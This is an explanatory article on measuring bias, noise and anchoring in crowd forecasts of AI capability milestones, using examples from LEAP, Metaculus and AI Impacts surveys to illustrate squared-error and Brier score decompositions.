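# Bias, noise and anchoring in forecasts of AI milestones

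## What is forecast, and what counts as error

A forecast of an AI milestone is a numerical estimate of how capable AI will be by a given date, or of when it will reach a given capability. The milestone can be a score on a mathematics test, the completion of a programming job that would take a person a full working day, or a system that outperforms professionals at nearly all desk work. No single person has a dependable method for producing these estimates, so the usual practice is to ask a group and report the mean or median of its answers, called the crowd forecast. How far to trust a crowd forecast depends on whether the group's members all err in the same direction or err in different directions for separate reasons.

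### A value, a date or a probability

Some forecasts give a value at a set date. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that typically take an expert hours or days. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, put a question about it to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who answer a new survey roughly every month. Panelists forecast the highest percentage accuracy that any AI model would have achieved by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031; *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording. For each date they entered a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Someone who enters 60, 75 and 85 sees one chance in four that the score ends below 60, and one in four that it ends above 85. The 25 points between 60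 and 85 measure that person's stated uncertainty, while disagreement is the spread between different people's answers.

Even a test score needs rules for deciding the outcome. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that developed FrontierMath, released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. FRI had already planned for such changes. If the problems change, it will commission a run on the April 2025 version, and if that proves impossible, it will settle the value with the help of outside experts. The choice matters because any shift in the official outcome shifts every forecaster's error by the same amount.

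A forecast can instead name the date of an event. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a long-running example from Metaculus, a website where anyone may register and forecast. More than 1,700 people have forecast when an AI system that meets a fixed list of criteria will first be publicly announced. Under the question's published rules, if people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

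Date questions have an awkward property: the event may never happen, and then nobody can say by how many years a forecast missed. The Metaculus crowd left 1.4% of its probability for the time after 2199, where the scale stops. FRI took the problem apart in a LEAP survey of April and May 2026, which it describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI here as a commercially available system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists then gave the year in which they expect that agreement, supposing it comes at all. (The outcome in this case is itself an opinion, that of the panel's majority.)

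The remaining form is the probability that an event happens by a fixed date. LEAP panelists estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. The forecast is a single percentage, and the outcome is yes or no.

A date and a probability can express the same belief. Someone whose median date for an event is the end of 2040 should give it a 50% chance of happening by then. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses this equivalence as a check, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. It randomly assigns some respondents to give probabilities for fixed years and the others to give years for fixed probabilities. The two sets of forecasts should agree but do not,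 a sign that the form of a question can shift a whole group's answers.

### Surveys, panels and tournaments

AI Impacts has repeated its survey, but each round is a one-off exercise. For the 2023 round, it contacted around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. It also ran rounds in 2016 and 2022, and by its own count 1,580 researchers took part in the 2024 round. Respondents received $50 for taking part, regardless of how careful their answers were. Some of their forecasts are for the next few years, and others are for decades away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, includes milestones that the researchers, in aggregate, gave at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, such as an AI system building a payment processing site from scratch. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers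 as rough estimates.

LEAP is a panel, so it surveys the same people repeatedly. Its first three surveys were answered by 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers), about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win further prizes for accuracy. Questions resolve at many different times, the earliest at the end of 2025, so FRI can check some forecasts while the panel is still running. FRI also repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so it could see how far each of them had moved. With a new sample, a change in the median may only reflect different people replying.

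Forecasters in a scored tournament compete on accuracy. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022 to forecast catastrophic risks and some nearer developments, including AI benchmarks. Participants deliberated in four stages, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. This design makes error harder to study, because people who have read one another's arguments no longer make independent mistakes. The forecasts also take years to check. Only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes when FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the next batch is due to resolve in 2030.

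Metaculus differs in some way from each of these types. Its forecasters volunteer, choose which questions to answer, and can revise an answer until the question closes. Their reward is mostly a score and a place in the site's rankings.

### Squared error and the Brier score

The squared error of a forecast is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a panelist forecasts a FrontierMath score of 75% and the best model reaches 95%. The gap is −20 points and the squared error is 400. A colleague who forecast 85% missed by half as much and has a squared error of 100, a quarter as large. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over many forecasts, and its square root is in percentage points, like the original gaps.

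For probabilities the same calculation has its own name, the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an AI-assisted solution of a Millennium Prize Problem scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it comes by the date and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it fails to come. Lower is better. Answering 50% to everything earns exactly 0.25 each time, a handy yardstick. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

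Squared distance is harder to read than plain distance, but it has advantages. A miss of 40 points often does more than twice the damage of a miss of 20, and squaring reflects that. Squaring also rewards honesty. Someone who believes 60% and reports 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.24 (a 60% chance of 0.16 and a 40% chance of 0.36). Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.40, which is worse. Under plain distance, the same exaggeration would improve the expected score from 0.48 to 0.40. Statisticians call a score proper if people get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues use two proper scores, the Brier score for probabilities and mean squared error for single-number estimates. For percentiles they use a different proper rule, based on distance without the square. They also caution that large prizes for the top few can tempt people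 to exaggerate even under proper scores.

For group forecasts, the main reason to use squared error is that the members' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the members' forecasts around that mean. Absolute errors generally don't split this way.

Squaring can give one extreme answer too much weight on date questions. If an event happens in 2035, a forecast of 2045 has a squared error of 100 and a forecast of 2135 has a squared error of 10,000, as much as a hundred forecasts that were each ten years off. Converting the dates into probabilities for a fixed year and taking the Brier score avoids this, because no single Brier score can exceed 1.

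### Wrong together, or scattered

Imagine two groups of five who forecast the same benchmark score, which turns out to be 60%.

| Group | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Gap between mean and outcome | Mean squared error of the members | Squared error of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 26, 30, 32, 34, 38 | 32 | −28 | 800 | 784 |
| Scattered | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

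Although a member picked at random does equally badly in either group, the crowd forecasts differ greatly. But before the outcome is known, the clustered group looks better because its members nearly agree.

A group's shared error on a question is its average forecast minus the outcome, here −28 points for the clustered group. Bias, or systematic error, is the part of the shared error that recurs in the same direction from question to question. A group with shared errors of −28, −25 and −31 on three benchmarks has a bias toward low scores. A group with shared errors of −28, +30 and −2 was badly wrong twice, but its errors cancel and don't suggest a bias. One question can therefore show a shared error but can't establish a bias. For example, a group that gives a yes-or-no event a 60% chance has a shared error of −0.4 if it happens and +0.6 if it doesn't, even if 60% was the best possible forecast.

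Forecasters may share an error because they have all read the same papers or extended the same trend line. The invitations may also have attracted people of one temperament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises this concern about expert surveys, where researchers who are optimistic about AI may be over-represented.

Noise is variation between forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. It can come from haste, arithmetic slips or an ambiguous question. FRI dropped one LEAP question, on the use of AI in school lessons, because forecasters had understood it in opposing ways, which explained part of the spread in their answers. Variation that is related to the outcome is information, as when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that later happen and low ones to events that do not. Disagreement between forecasters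 can contain both noise and information, and there is no way to tell them apart on a single question.

Whether a group's error is mostly noise or mostly bias determines whether adding forecasters is worthwhile. Suppose the scattered five came from a large population whose forecasts average 60, with a mean squared distance of 800 from that average, and that these people err independently. The zero in the table was then luck, because the mean of five such people has an expected squared error of 800 / 5 = 160. With 50 people the figure falls to 16, and with 500 to 1.6. Now suppose the clustered five came from a population with an average of 32 and a mean squared distance of 16, again with independent errors. The expected squared error is 787.2 with five people and 784.03 with 500, so the extra 495 forecasters barely reduce it. Averaging over more people reduces noise but not bias or any other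 error the members share. Reducing those errors requires changing who answers, what they know or how the question is worded.

An organiser can easily change what forecasters see before they answer. A reference value is a number that all of them see, such as the current score, a trend line or the crowd's median. LEAP's FrontierMath question came with the best score at the time, 19%, and the Metaculus page shows the community's quartiles beside the user's own. Reference values can be inaccurate. For a question about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, LEAP gave its panelists a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version supported a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%, about twice the figure every panelist saw. Without a comparison group that saw another baseline, it is impossible to tell whether the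 2% figure lowered their forecasts.

Anchoring is the movement of a judgment toward a number the person has just seen, whether or not that number is informative. Its size, called the pull and written *w*, is how far the forecast moves toward this reference value as a share of the full distance. A forecaster who would have said 60, but sees 20 and answers 50, has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so *w* is 0.25. At *w* = 0 the reference value has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the forecaster repeats it. Because everyone in the group sees the same number, a common pull draws their forecasts closer together, and it can move their average toward the outcome or away from it.

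## Splitting the squared error of a group

### One question

Suppose five people forecast the best score on a benchmark at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and the best model then reaches 70%. Their mean forecast is 40, so the shared error is −30 points. Each person's own error has two pieces: the distance from the forecast to the group's mean, and the distance from the mean to the outcome. For the person who answered 20, the error of −50 is −20 plus −30. With *x* for one forecast, *c* for the mean of the group and *y* for the outcome:

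x − y = (x − c) + (c − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (x − c)² + (c − y)² + 2(x − c)(c − y)

Now average over the group. The factor (c − y) is the same for everyone, and the distances x − c add up to zero because *c* is the mean. The last term therefore vanishes, which leaves

average of (x − y)² = (c − y)² + average of (x − c)²

The average squared error of the members equals the squared shared error plus the variance of the forecasts.

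| Forecast | Error | Squared error | Distance from mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −50 | 2,500 | −20 | 400 |
| 30 | −40 | 1,600 | −10 | 100 |
| 40 | −30 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −20 | 400 | +10 | 100 |
| 60 | −10 | 100 | +20 | 400 |
| Average | −30 | 1,100 | 0 | 200 |

The squared shared error is 900, and 900 + 200 = 1,100. (The variance has to divide by the number of forecasters, five. The usual sample variance in a spreadsheet divides by four, and then the sum doesn't come out.)

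In his slides *Leveraging Diversity*, Scott Page rearranges the identity and calls it the diversity prediction theorem. The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error minus the variance, or "diversity". His example uses guesses of a steer's weight that the statistician Francis Galton collected from a competition at a livestock fair. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the variance was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. Taking square roots gives an error of about 54 pounds for a typical guess and less than one pound for the mean of the guesses.

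A more varied group isn't necessarily more accurate, though Page's version is easily read that way. If the five forecasters spread out to 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the variance rises from 200 to 800, the average squared error rises from 1,100 to 1,700, and the crowd still misses by 30 points. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that Page has only rearranged a textbook formula, which gives nobody a reason to defer to the majority. The objection is right about the algebra. The identity guarantees that the squared error of the group's mean is never larger than its members' average squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) extends this guarantee, which is weaker than the identity itself, to any strictly convex measure of error, meaning one that grows ever more steeply with distance. The exact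 split holds for squared error and the other Bregman divergences, but not for every convex measure.

Neither result shows how the mean compares with the best members. The people who answered 50 and 60 both beat the mean of 40. Earlier work cited in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2015) found that roughly a third of individual economic forecasts were more accurate than the consensus, though the forecasters who beat it changed from one occasion to the next.

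Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the same equation in their book *Noise* (2021). In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives it as mean squared error = bias squared + noise squared, and calls it "completely trivial" but extremely important. Their bias is the average error, which on a single question is the shared error, here −30. Their noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise squared is 200 here.

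An organisation can measure the noise term without knowing the correct answer. In what the book calls a noise audit, employees who do interchangeable work judge the same realistic case, and the organisation measures how much their answers vary. Executives at an insurance company expected about 10% variability among underwriters, but the audit found about 55%. An organiser of forecasts can likewise compute the 200 on the day the answers come in, but can't compute the 900 until the outcome is known. However, a noise audit is based on the assumption that all variation is unwanted, and differences between forecasters can also carry information.

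Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's conclusion that reducing noise lowers overall error as much as reducing bias by the same amount. That holds for a member picked at random, such as the one underwriter an insurance customer gets, but not for a crowd forecast. If the five forecasters talk until all of them answer 40, their average squared error falls from 1,100 to 900, but the squared error of the crowd's forecast stays at 900.

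### Many questions

With several outcomes, one can examine how much of the shared error recurs. The formal precedent comes from economics, where panels of forecasters have predicted growth and inflation for decades. Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, organized such forecasts by forecaster, target year and lead time. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng build on that approach and write each error as the sum of an individual bias, a component common to all forecasters, and an individual error. (They subtract the forecast from the outcome, so their signs are the opposite of those used here.) The common component is the combined effect of all shocks that arrive between the forecast and the end of the target year, so even perfect forecasters would share it.

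To judge a crowd, it helps to regroup these pieces slightly. The lean that the whole group has in common counts as bias, and a single person's departure from that lean stays with the individual. Each error is then

error = bias + question-specific shared error + individual deviation

The question-specific part averages zero over questions, and the individual part averages zero over people. If the parts are unrelated to one another, their squares add up in the same way as before:

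members' mean squared error = bias² + variance of the question-specific shared errors + variance of the individual deviations

Suppose the five forecasters answer three more questions.

| Question | Shared error | Squared shared error | Variance of forecasts | Members' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| B | −10 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| C | −20 | 400 | 250 | 650 |
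| D | +20 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Average | −10 | 450 | 200 | 650 |

The average shared error, −10, is the estimate of bias, and its square is 100. The four shared errors differ from that average by −20, 0, −10 and +30 points, and the mean of the squared differences is 350. So 650 = 100 + 350 + 200. Correcting the group's forecasts upward by 10 points would have removed only the 100. A fixed correction cannot remove the 350, because it came from surprises that differed from question to question.

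Most of the squared error in economists' forecasts is shared across the group. Lahiri and colleagues studied inflation and output forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel, for 1991 to 2013 and eight lead times. The root mean squared error of the average forecast was 8 to 19% below the members' own for inflation and 1 to 8% below for output growth. In squared terms, disagreement made up about 15 to 34% of the members' error for inflation and 2 to 15% for growth, and the rest was error in the group's average. The panel had gaps, and the estimates that filled them tend to understate disagreement. But a second version, built from the percentiles of the answers, gave similar reductions in root mean squared error: 4 to 23% for inflation and 2 to 12% for growth.

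They also found that systematic bias was small compared with the other two parts, and they assume it fades away in their large-sample results. One reason they give is that forecasters' biases shrink with experience. An economist who forecasts growth sees the outcome within a year or two and can adjust. Someone who forecasts when AGI will arrive may never get that feedback, so the assumption is much weaker for long-range AI questions.

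### Adding forecasters

If individual deviations are independent, averaging *n* people divides only the last of the three parts by *n*:

crowd's mean squared error = bias² + variance of the question-specific shared errors + (variance of the individual deviations) / n

Lahiri and colleagues prove that the squared error of the average forecast approaches the variance of the common shock as the numbers of forecasters and target years grow.

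The four-question table needs a small correction before anyone can use it to plan a larger panel. The mean of five people still contains a fifth of their individual noise, so some of the 450 is noise. The 200 is also too low, because the five forecasts lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the population they came from. Multiplying it by 5/4 gives 250. A fifth of that is 50, and subtracting it from the 450 leaves 400. For a crowd of *n* drawn from the same population, the mean squared error should therefore be about 400 + 250/n, which is 650 for one person, 450 for five, 405 for fifty and 400.5 for five hundred.

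Page gives an equivalent formula in terms of covariance, a measure of how far two people's errors rise and fall together from question to question:

expected squared error of the crowd = bias² + variance / n + covariance × (n − 1) / n

In the example, subtracting the 50 of noise from the 350 leaves a covariance of 300. This covariance between members is the same quantity as the question-specific shared error. The variance of one person's errors around the bias is 300 + 250 = 550. With five people, the formula gives 100 + 110 + 240 = 450, as it should. The correlation between two members' errors is 300/550, or about 0.55.

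Correlation sets a floor under the crowd's error. Take unbiased forecasters whose errors each have a variance of 400, a typical miss of 20 points:

| Forecasters | Crowd's squared error, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 40 | 76 | 220 |
| 100 | 4 | 43.6 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 40.4 | 200.2 |

The floor is the correlation times the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people do no better than two independent ones would, and at 0.1 no better than ten. Adding ninety more forecasters of the same kind to a group of ten with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error very little. If the ten instead included people who work from different evidence, and this lowered the correlation to 0.1, the error would fall from 220 to 76.

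Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when everyone weighs the evidence correctly. Lahiri and colleagues work through a case in which every forecaster has one piece of public evidence and one piece of private evidence and weighs each by its reliability. If both kinds have an error variance of 400, each forecaster gives them equal weight and has an expected squared error of 200. Averaging the forecasts shrinks the private errors but not the error in the public evidence, which everyone shares. The average of ten such forecasts has an expected squared error of 110, and the average of a very large number has one close to 100.

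The margin around a crowd forecast is conventionally based on the past errors of the average forecast. Lahiri and colleagues argue for using the members' mean squared error instead, which adds the members' disagreement to the squared error of the average. They reason that a policymaker can't tell in advance which forecaster to trust and so faces the risk of a typical member. They accept that this widens the bands, but expect them to be more credible in the long run. For someone who will act on the published mean, though, the conventional measure is the relevant one because it shows how far that mean has missed. Adding disagreement is a reasonable precaution when only a few outcomes exist, but it offers little protection when the members agree closely and are wrong.

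### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* sorts individual deviations into three kinds by cause, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. Level noise is a difference between people's average answers. For example, some judges give harsher sentences for bank robbery than others. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when underwriters price the same policy differently. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The variances of the three kinds add up to the total variance.

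Three forecasters who each answer three questions once show how far ordinary data can take the split.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Person's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 46 | 32 | 54 | 44 |
| Forecaster B | 28 | 50 | 72 | 50 |
| Forecaster C | 46 | 68 | 54 | 56 |
| Question's mean | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The variance of the forecasts within each question averages 120. The personal means are 6 points below, equal to, and 6 points above the overall mean, which gives a level variance of 24. If these people differed only in level, A would have answered 34 to the first question, 6 below that question's mean. A answered 46, and the extra 12 points are a pattern deviation. The nine pattern deviations have a variance of 96, and 24 + 96 = 120. With so few questions, some of the 24 is pattern noise that hasn't averaged out.

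None of these calculations requires knowing the outcome, but they do require the same people to answer several questions. A survey that asks each respondent only one question isn't enough. The 96 still combines stable pattern noise with occasion noise, because we can't tell from a single answer whether A always rates the first benchmark as easy or only did so that afternoon. To separate the two, each person has to answer the same question twice. If the squared difference between a person's two answers averages 72, the occasion variance is half of that, 36, because both answers contain occasion noise. Stable pattern noise is then 96 − 36 = 60.

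It is hard to measure occasion noise by asking forecasters the same question twice. In a passage that Hai-Jew quotes, Kahneman and his co-authors point out that people who recognise a problem reproduce their earlier answer. Waiting until they have forgotten it works for old mammograms, but AI forecasters read the news in the meantime. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 people its question about 2040 again in 2026, any change in a person's answer could reflect new evidence, occasion noise or both. One remedy is to hide a few reworded repeats within a single long survey. Another is to follow the same forecasters through many rounds and estimate how they react to news, which helps separate those reactions from unexplained changes. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* (2023) uses the second method on economic surveys, because a single round cannot distinguish noise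 from lasting differences between forecasters.

A study by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, which *Noise* also discusses, suggests that occasion noise can be a small part of the total variance. Averaging a person's first and second guesses was more accurate than using either one, but the gain was only about a tenth of the gain from asking somebody else. This is because a second guess from the same person reduces only occasion noise, while a guess from another person also reduces level and pattern noise. If the two guesses were equally good and independent, a ratio of one tenth would mean that occasion noise made up about a tenth of the total variance. The second guesses were worse, and people partly repeat themselves, so the true share could be higher. Waiting before the second guess made the gain much larger.

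Level noise can make a fixed panel biased. If people's levels vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average level of a random panel of nine has a standard deviation of 5. The panel's lean recurs on every question, so it appears as bias when the forecasts are compared with outcomes. Adding people to the panel averages out this lean, but adding questions does not. On a site like Metaculus, where people choose which questions to answer, the mix of optimists and pessimists can differ between questions, which turns level noise into question-specific shared error.

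### Bias or one common surprise

Four benchmark questions resolve in the same year, and the group's forecasts were 20 points too low on average. Whether that shows a bias depends on how the four errors are correlated. Suppose the question-specific errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimate of bias, which is the average of the four shared errors, then has a standard error of 20/√4 = 10 points. The group's average error is two standard errors from zero, which is moderately good evidence of a bias.

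But one new training method can lift mathematics, programming and science scores together. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation *r*, the standard error for *Q* questions becomes

standard error = standard deviation × √((1 + (Q − 1) × r) / Q)

With r = 0.8 and four questions, the standard error is 20 × √(3.4/4), or about 18. A miss of 20 points is now hardly more than one standard error, and an unbiased group would often miss by that much. Adding similar questions barely helps. A hundred questions would reduce the standard error to 2 if they were independent, but only to 17.9 at a correlation of 0.8. A hundred benchmarks this correlated provide little more information than one, just as a thousand like-minded forecasters can provide only as much as two independent ones.

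Long lead times create the same problem across years. In Lahiri and colleagues' model, a forecast's common error is the sum of all the shocks up to its target date, so forecasts with overlapping periods share shocks. If one forecast is made at the start of 2026 for the end of 2028 and another at the start of 2027 for the end of 2029, both errors include the shocks of 2027 and 2028. If yearly shocks are independent and have equal variance, the two errors have a correlation of two thirds. Three annual rounds of three-year forecasts are therefore worth much less than three independent tests.

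The same difficulty applies to probability forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, consider it difficult and "arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias on a single event, and estimate both from forecasts of many events. The estimate of bias is only informative if those events are reasonably independent. A cautious organiser can average the errors on questions that one development would move together, count that average as a single observation, and see how many observations are left. Often there will be only one or two. The data then can't show whether the group's next errors will go the same way, even if the past ones were large and all in one direction.

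### How the scale changes the split

The size of each part, and sometimes the direction of the shared error, depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose that at the start of 2026, five people expect an event at the start of 2028, 2030, 2034, 2042 and 2058, which are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years away. One can measure errors in years or in the base-2 logarithm of the wait, which rises by one each time the wait doubles. On the log scale, the forecasts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their mean is 3, or eight years.

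| Event happens | Scale | Mean forecast | Shared error | Squared shared error | Variance | Shared part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | Years | 12.4 | +10.4 | 108.2 | 119.0 | 48% |
| Start of 2028 | Doublings | 3 | +2 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Start of 2036 | Years | 12.4 | +2.4 | 5.8 | 119.0 | 5% |
| Start of 2036 | Doublings | 3 | −0.32 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |

If the event comes in 2028, variance makes up slightly more of the group's squared error than squared bias does when the error is measured in years, but squared bias makes up most of it when the error is measured in doublings. If the event comes in 2036, the group's average forecast was too late in years and too early in doublings. Much of the difference between the two measures comes from the person who answered 2058, who accounts for 65% of the variance in years and 40% in doublings.

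The better scale depends on how the forecast will be used. Years suit a reader for whom the harm of a miss depends on its length in calendar time, such as a ministry that has to pass a law before the event. Doublings suit a comparison of near and distant events, because a two-year miss is a larger relative error in a three-year forecast than in a thirty-year one. Errors on the log scale also depend on the date of the survey, because the waiting time is measured from that date. An organiser should choose the scale before the outcomes are known, since afterwards it is easy to find one that makes the group look unbiased.

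Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores can be measured in percentage points or in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Moving from 95 to 99% is 4 points, the same as moving from 50 to 54%, but in log-odds it is about ten times as far. Log-odds therefore give great weight to errors near the top of a test, and they are undefined for a score of exactly 0 or 100%. Yes-or-no events always resolve to 0 or 100%, so the squared error of a probability against its outcome has to be calculated on the ordinary probability scale.

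Near the ends of the percentage scale, noise can also produce shared error. For example, three forecasters whose views scatter evenly, in log-odds, around 95% might answer 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The scale has much more room below 95% than above it, so their mean is 89%, which is too low if 95% was the right forecast. Satopää and colleagues avoid this by defining noise on the probit scale, which turns a probability into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2). On that scale, adding noise widens the spread of forecasts without moving their average, while adding bias only moves the average.

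Many surveys publish the median, but the identity holds only for the mean. In the example with dates, the median forecast is eight years. If the event comes after two, the median's squared error is 36, and the average squared distance of the forecasts from the median is 138.4. These add up to 174.4, but the members' average squared error is 227.2. The missing 52.8 is the cross term from the derivation, which doesn't vanish here because the forecasts' differences from the median don't add up to zero. It is therefore better to score the median directly than to try to find the noise by subtraction. An advantage of the median is that, for an odd number of forecasters, it gives the same answer on either scale, here eight years, or 2034, while averaging gives 12.4 years on one and eight on the other.

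Some people answer "never". Suppose the forecaster who said 2058 had done so. Dropping the answer lowers the mean to 7.5 years and makes the group look more confident of an early date, because it removes the strongest doubter. Recording it as 2100 gives a mean of 20.8 years and a variance of about 731. Recording it as 2200 gives a mean of 40.8 years and a variance of about 4,459, so most of the "noise" comes from an arbitrary choice by whoever coded the data. The median stays at eight years in both cases, provided that "never" counts as later than every date and fewer than half the group chose it. Probabilities for a fixed year also avoid this problem, since "never" becomes 0%.

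## Separating noise from information in probability forecasts

If a forecaster gives every event the same probability, the forecasts have no variance and don't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. Good forecasts vary from question to question because the evidence varies. Finding out how much of a forecaster's variation is noise requires comparing forecasts with outcomes over many questions.

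### A game with two coins

Satopää and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game. In each round, a researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should always answer 0.25, which is the base rate (the share of rounds in which the event happens). Someone who sees the first toss should answer 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and these answers have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome (1 for two heads, 0 for anything else) is also 0.0625. The variance and covariance are equal whenever forecasters weigh their evidence correctly, and all the variance in their forecasts is then information.

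Now suppose a forecaster hears the results of two tosses and believes that both count, although one of them comes from an unrelated coin. The forecaster answers 1 after hearing two heads and 0 otherwise. With three coins there are eight equally likely cases. The answer is correctly 0 in five of them, correctly 1 in one, and wrong in two. The mean is still 0.25, so the forecasts are unbiased, but their variance has risen to 0.1875 while the covariance has stayed at 0.0625. They therefore contain 0.0625 of information, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

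Multiplying out the squared error shows what each part does to accuracy:

mean Brier score = variance of the outcomes + (mean forecast − base rate)² + noise − information

Here, information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise is the variance of the forecasts minus that covariance. In this game, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for every forecaster.

| What the forecaster hears | Answers | Variance | Information | Noise | Mean Brier score |
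|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss, taken for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| One real toss and one unrelated toss | 0 or 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Both real tosses | 0 or 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |

The last two forecasters give the same answers equally often, so a reader can tell them apart only by checking the outcomes. One is always right, while the other would do better by answering 0.25 every time.

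Another of the paper's forecasters shows a weakness in the formula. This forecaster sees the first toss but wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so answers 0 or 0.6. The mean answer is 0.30, which is too high. The formula counts only 0.0025 of the resulting error as squared bias and 0.015 as noise, even though the forecaster responds to nothing irrelevant. Because a probability can't fall below 0, the mistaken belief raises the answer after heads without changing the answer after tails, which widens the gap between the two forecasts.

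### Reliability and resolution

Weather forecasters have long used a different split. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who led the LEAP paper) published it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

mean Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is again the variance of the outcomes. The other two terms are calculated by sorting the forecasts into bins, such as all forecasts of 30%, and finding how often the events in each bin happened. Reliability is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and its observed frequency, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the bins' frequencies and the overall base rate. It is high if the forecaster separates events that usually happen from events that rarely do.

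Reliability and resolution are also differences between scores, as *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out. When the forecaster who hears one real and one unrelated toss answers 1, two heads have come up half the time. When the answer is 0, they have come up one time in six. Replacing the answers with these frequencies would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.167, and this improvement of 0.083 is the reliability term. The recalibrated score is also 0.021 better than the 0.1875 from always forecasting the base rate, and this difference is the resolution term.

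Recalibration doesn't undo the harm, though. Someone who could ignore the unrelated toss would score 0.125. In Murphy's split, noise worsens the reliability term and lowers resolution, which makes the forecaster look less informed than they are. Bias also worsens reliability. The forecaster who believes in the 60% coin has a reliability term of 0.005, but whether the cause was a steady bias or a response to irrelevant news can't be identified from that term alone. The remedies differ, since bias calls for a correction in one direction and noise for averaging or a more consistent method.

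*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that decomposing the score requires rounding the forecasts and gives biased estimates of the values that a very large sample would show. The bias is a problem when bins are small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 30% to ten independent events, the expected squared difference between the observed frequency and 30% is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021, from chance alone. That is about twice the penalty for being wrong by 10 percentage points on every question. For this reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes that the terms calculated from observed frequencies make the gains from recalibration look larger than they are.

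### The hidden scale of the BIN model

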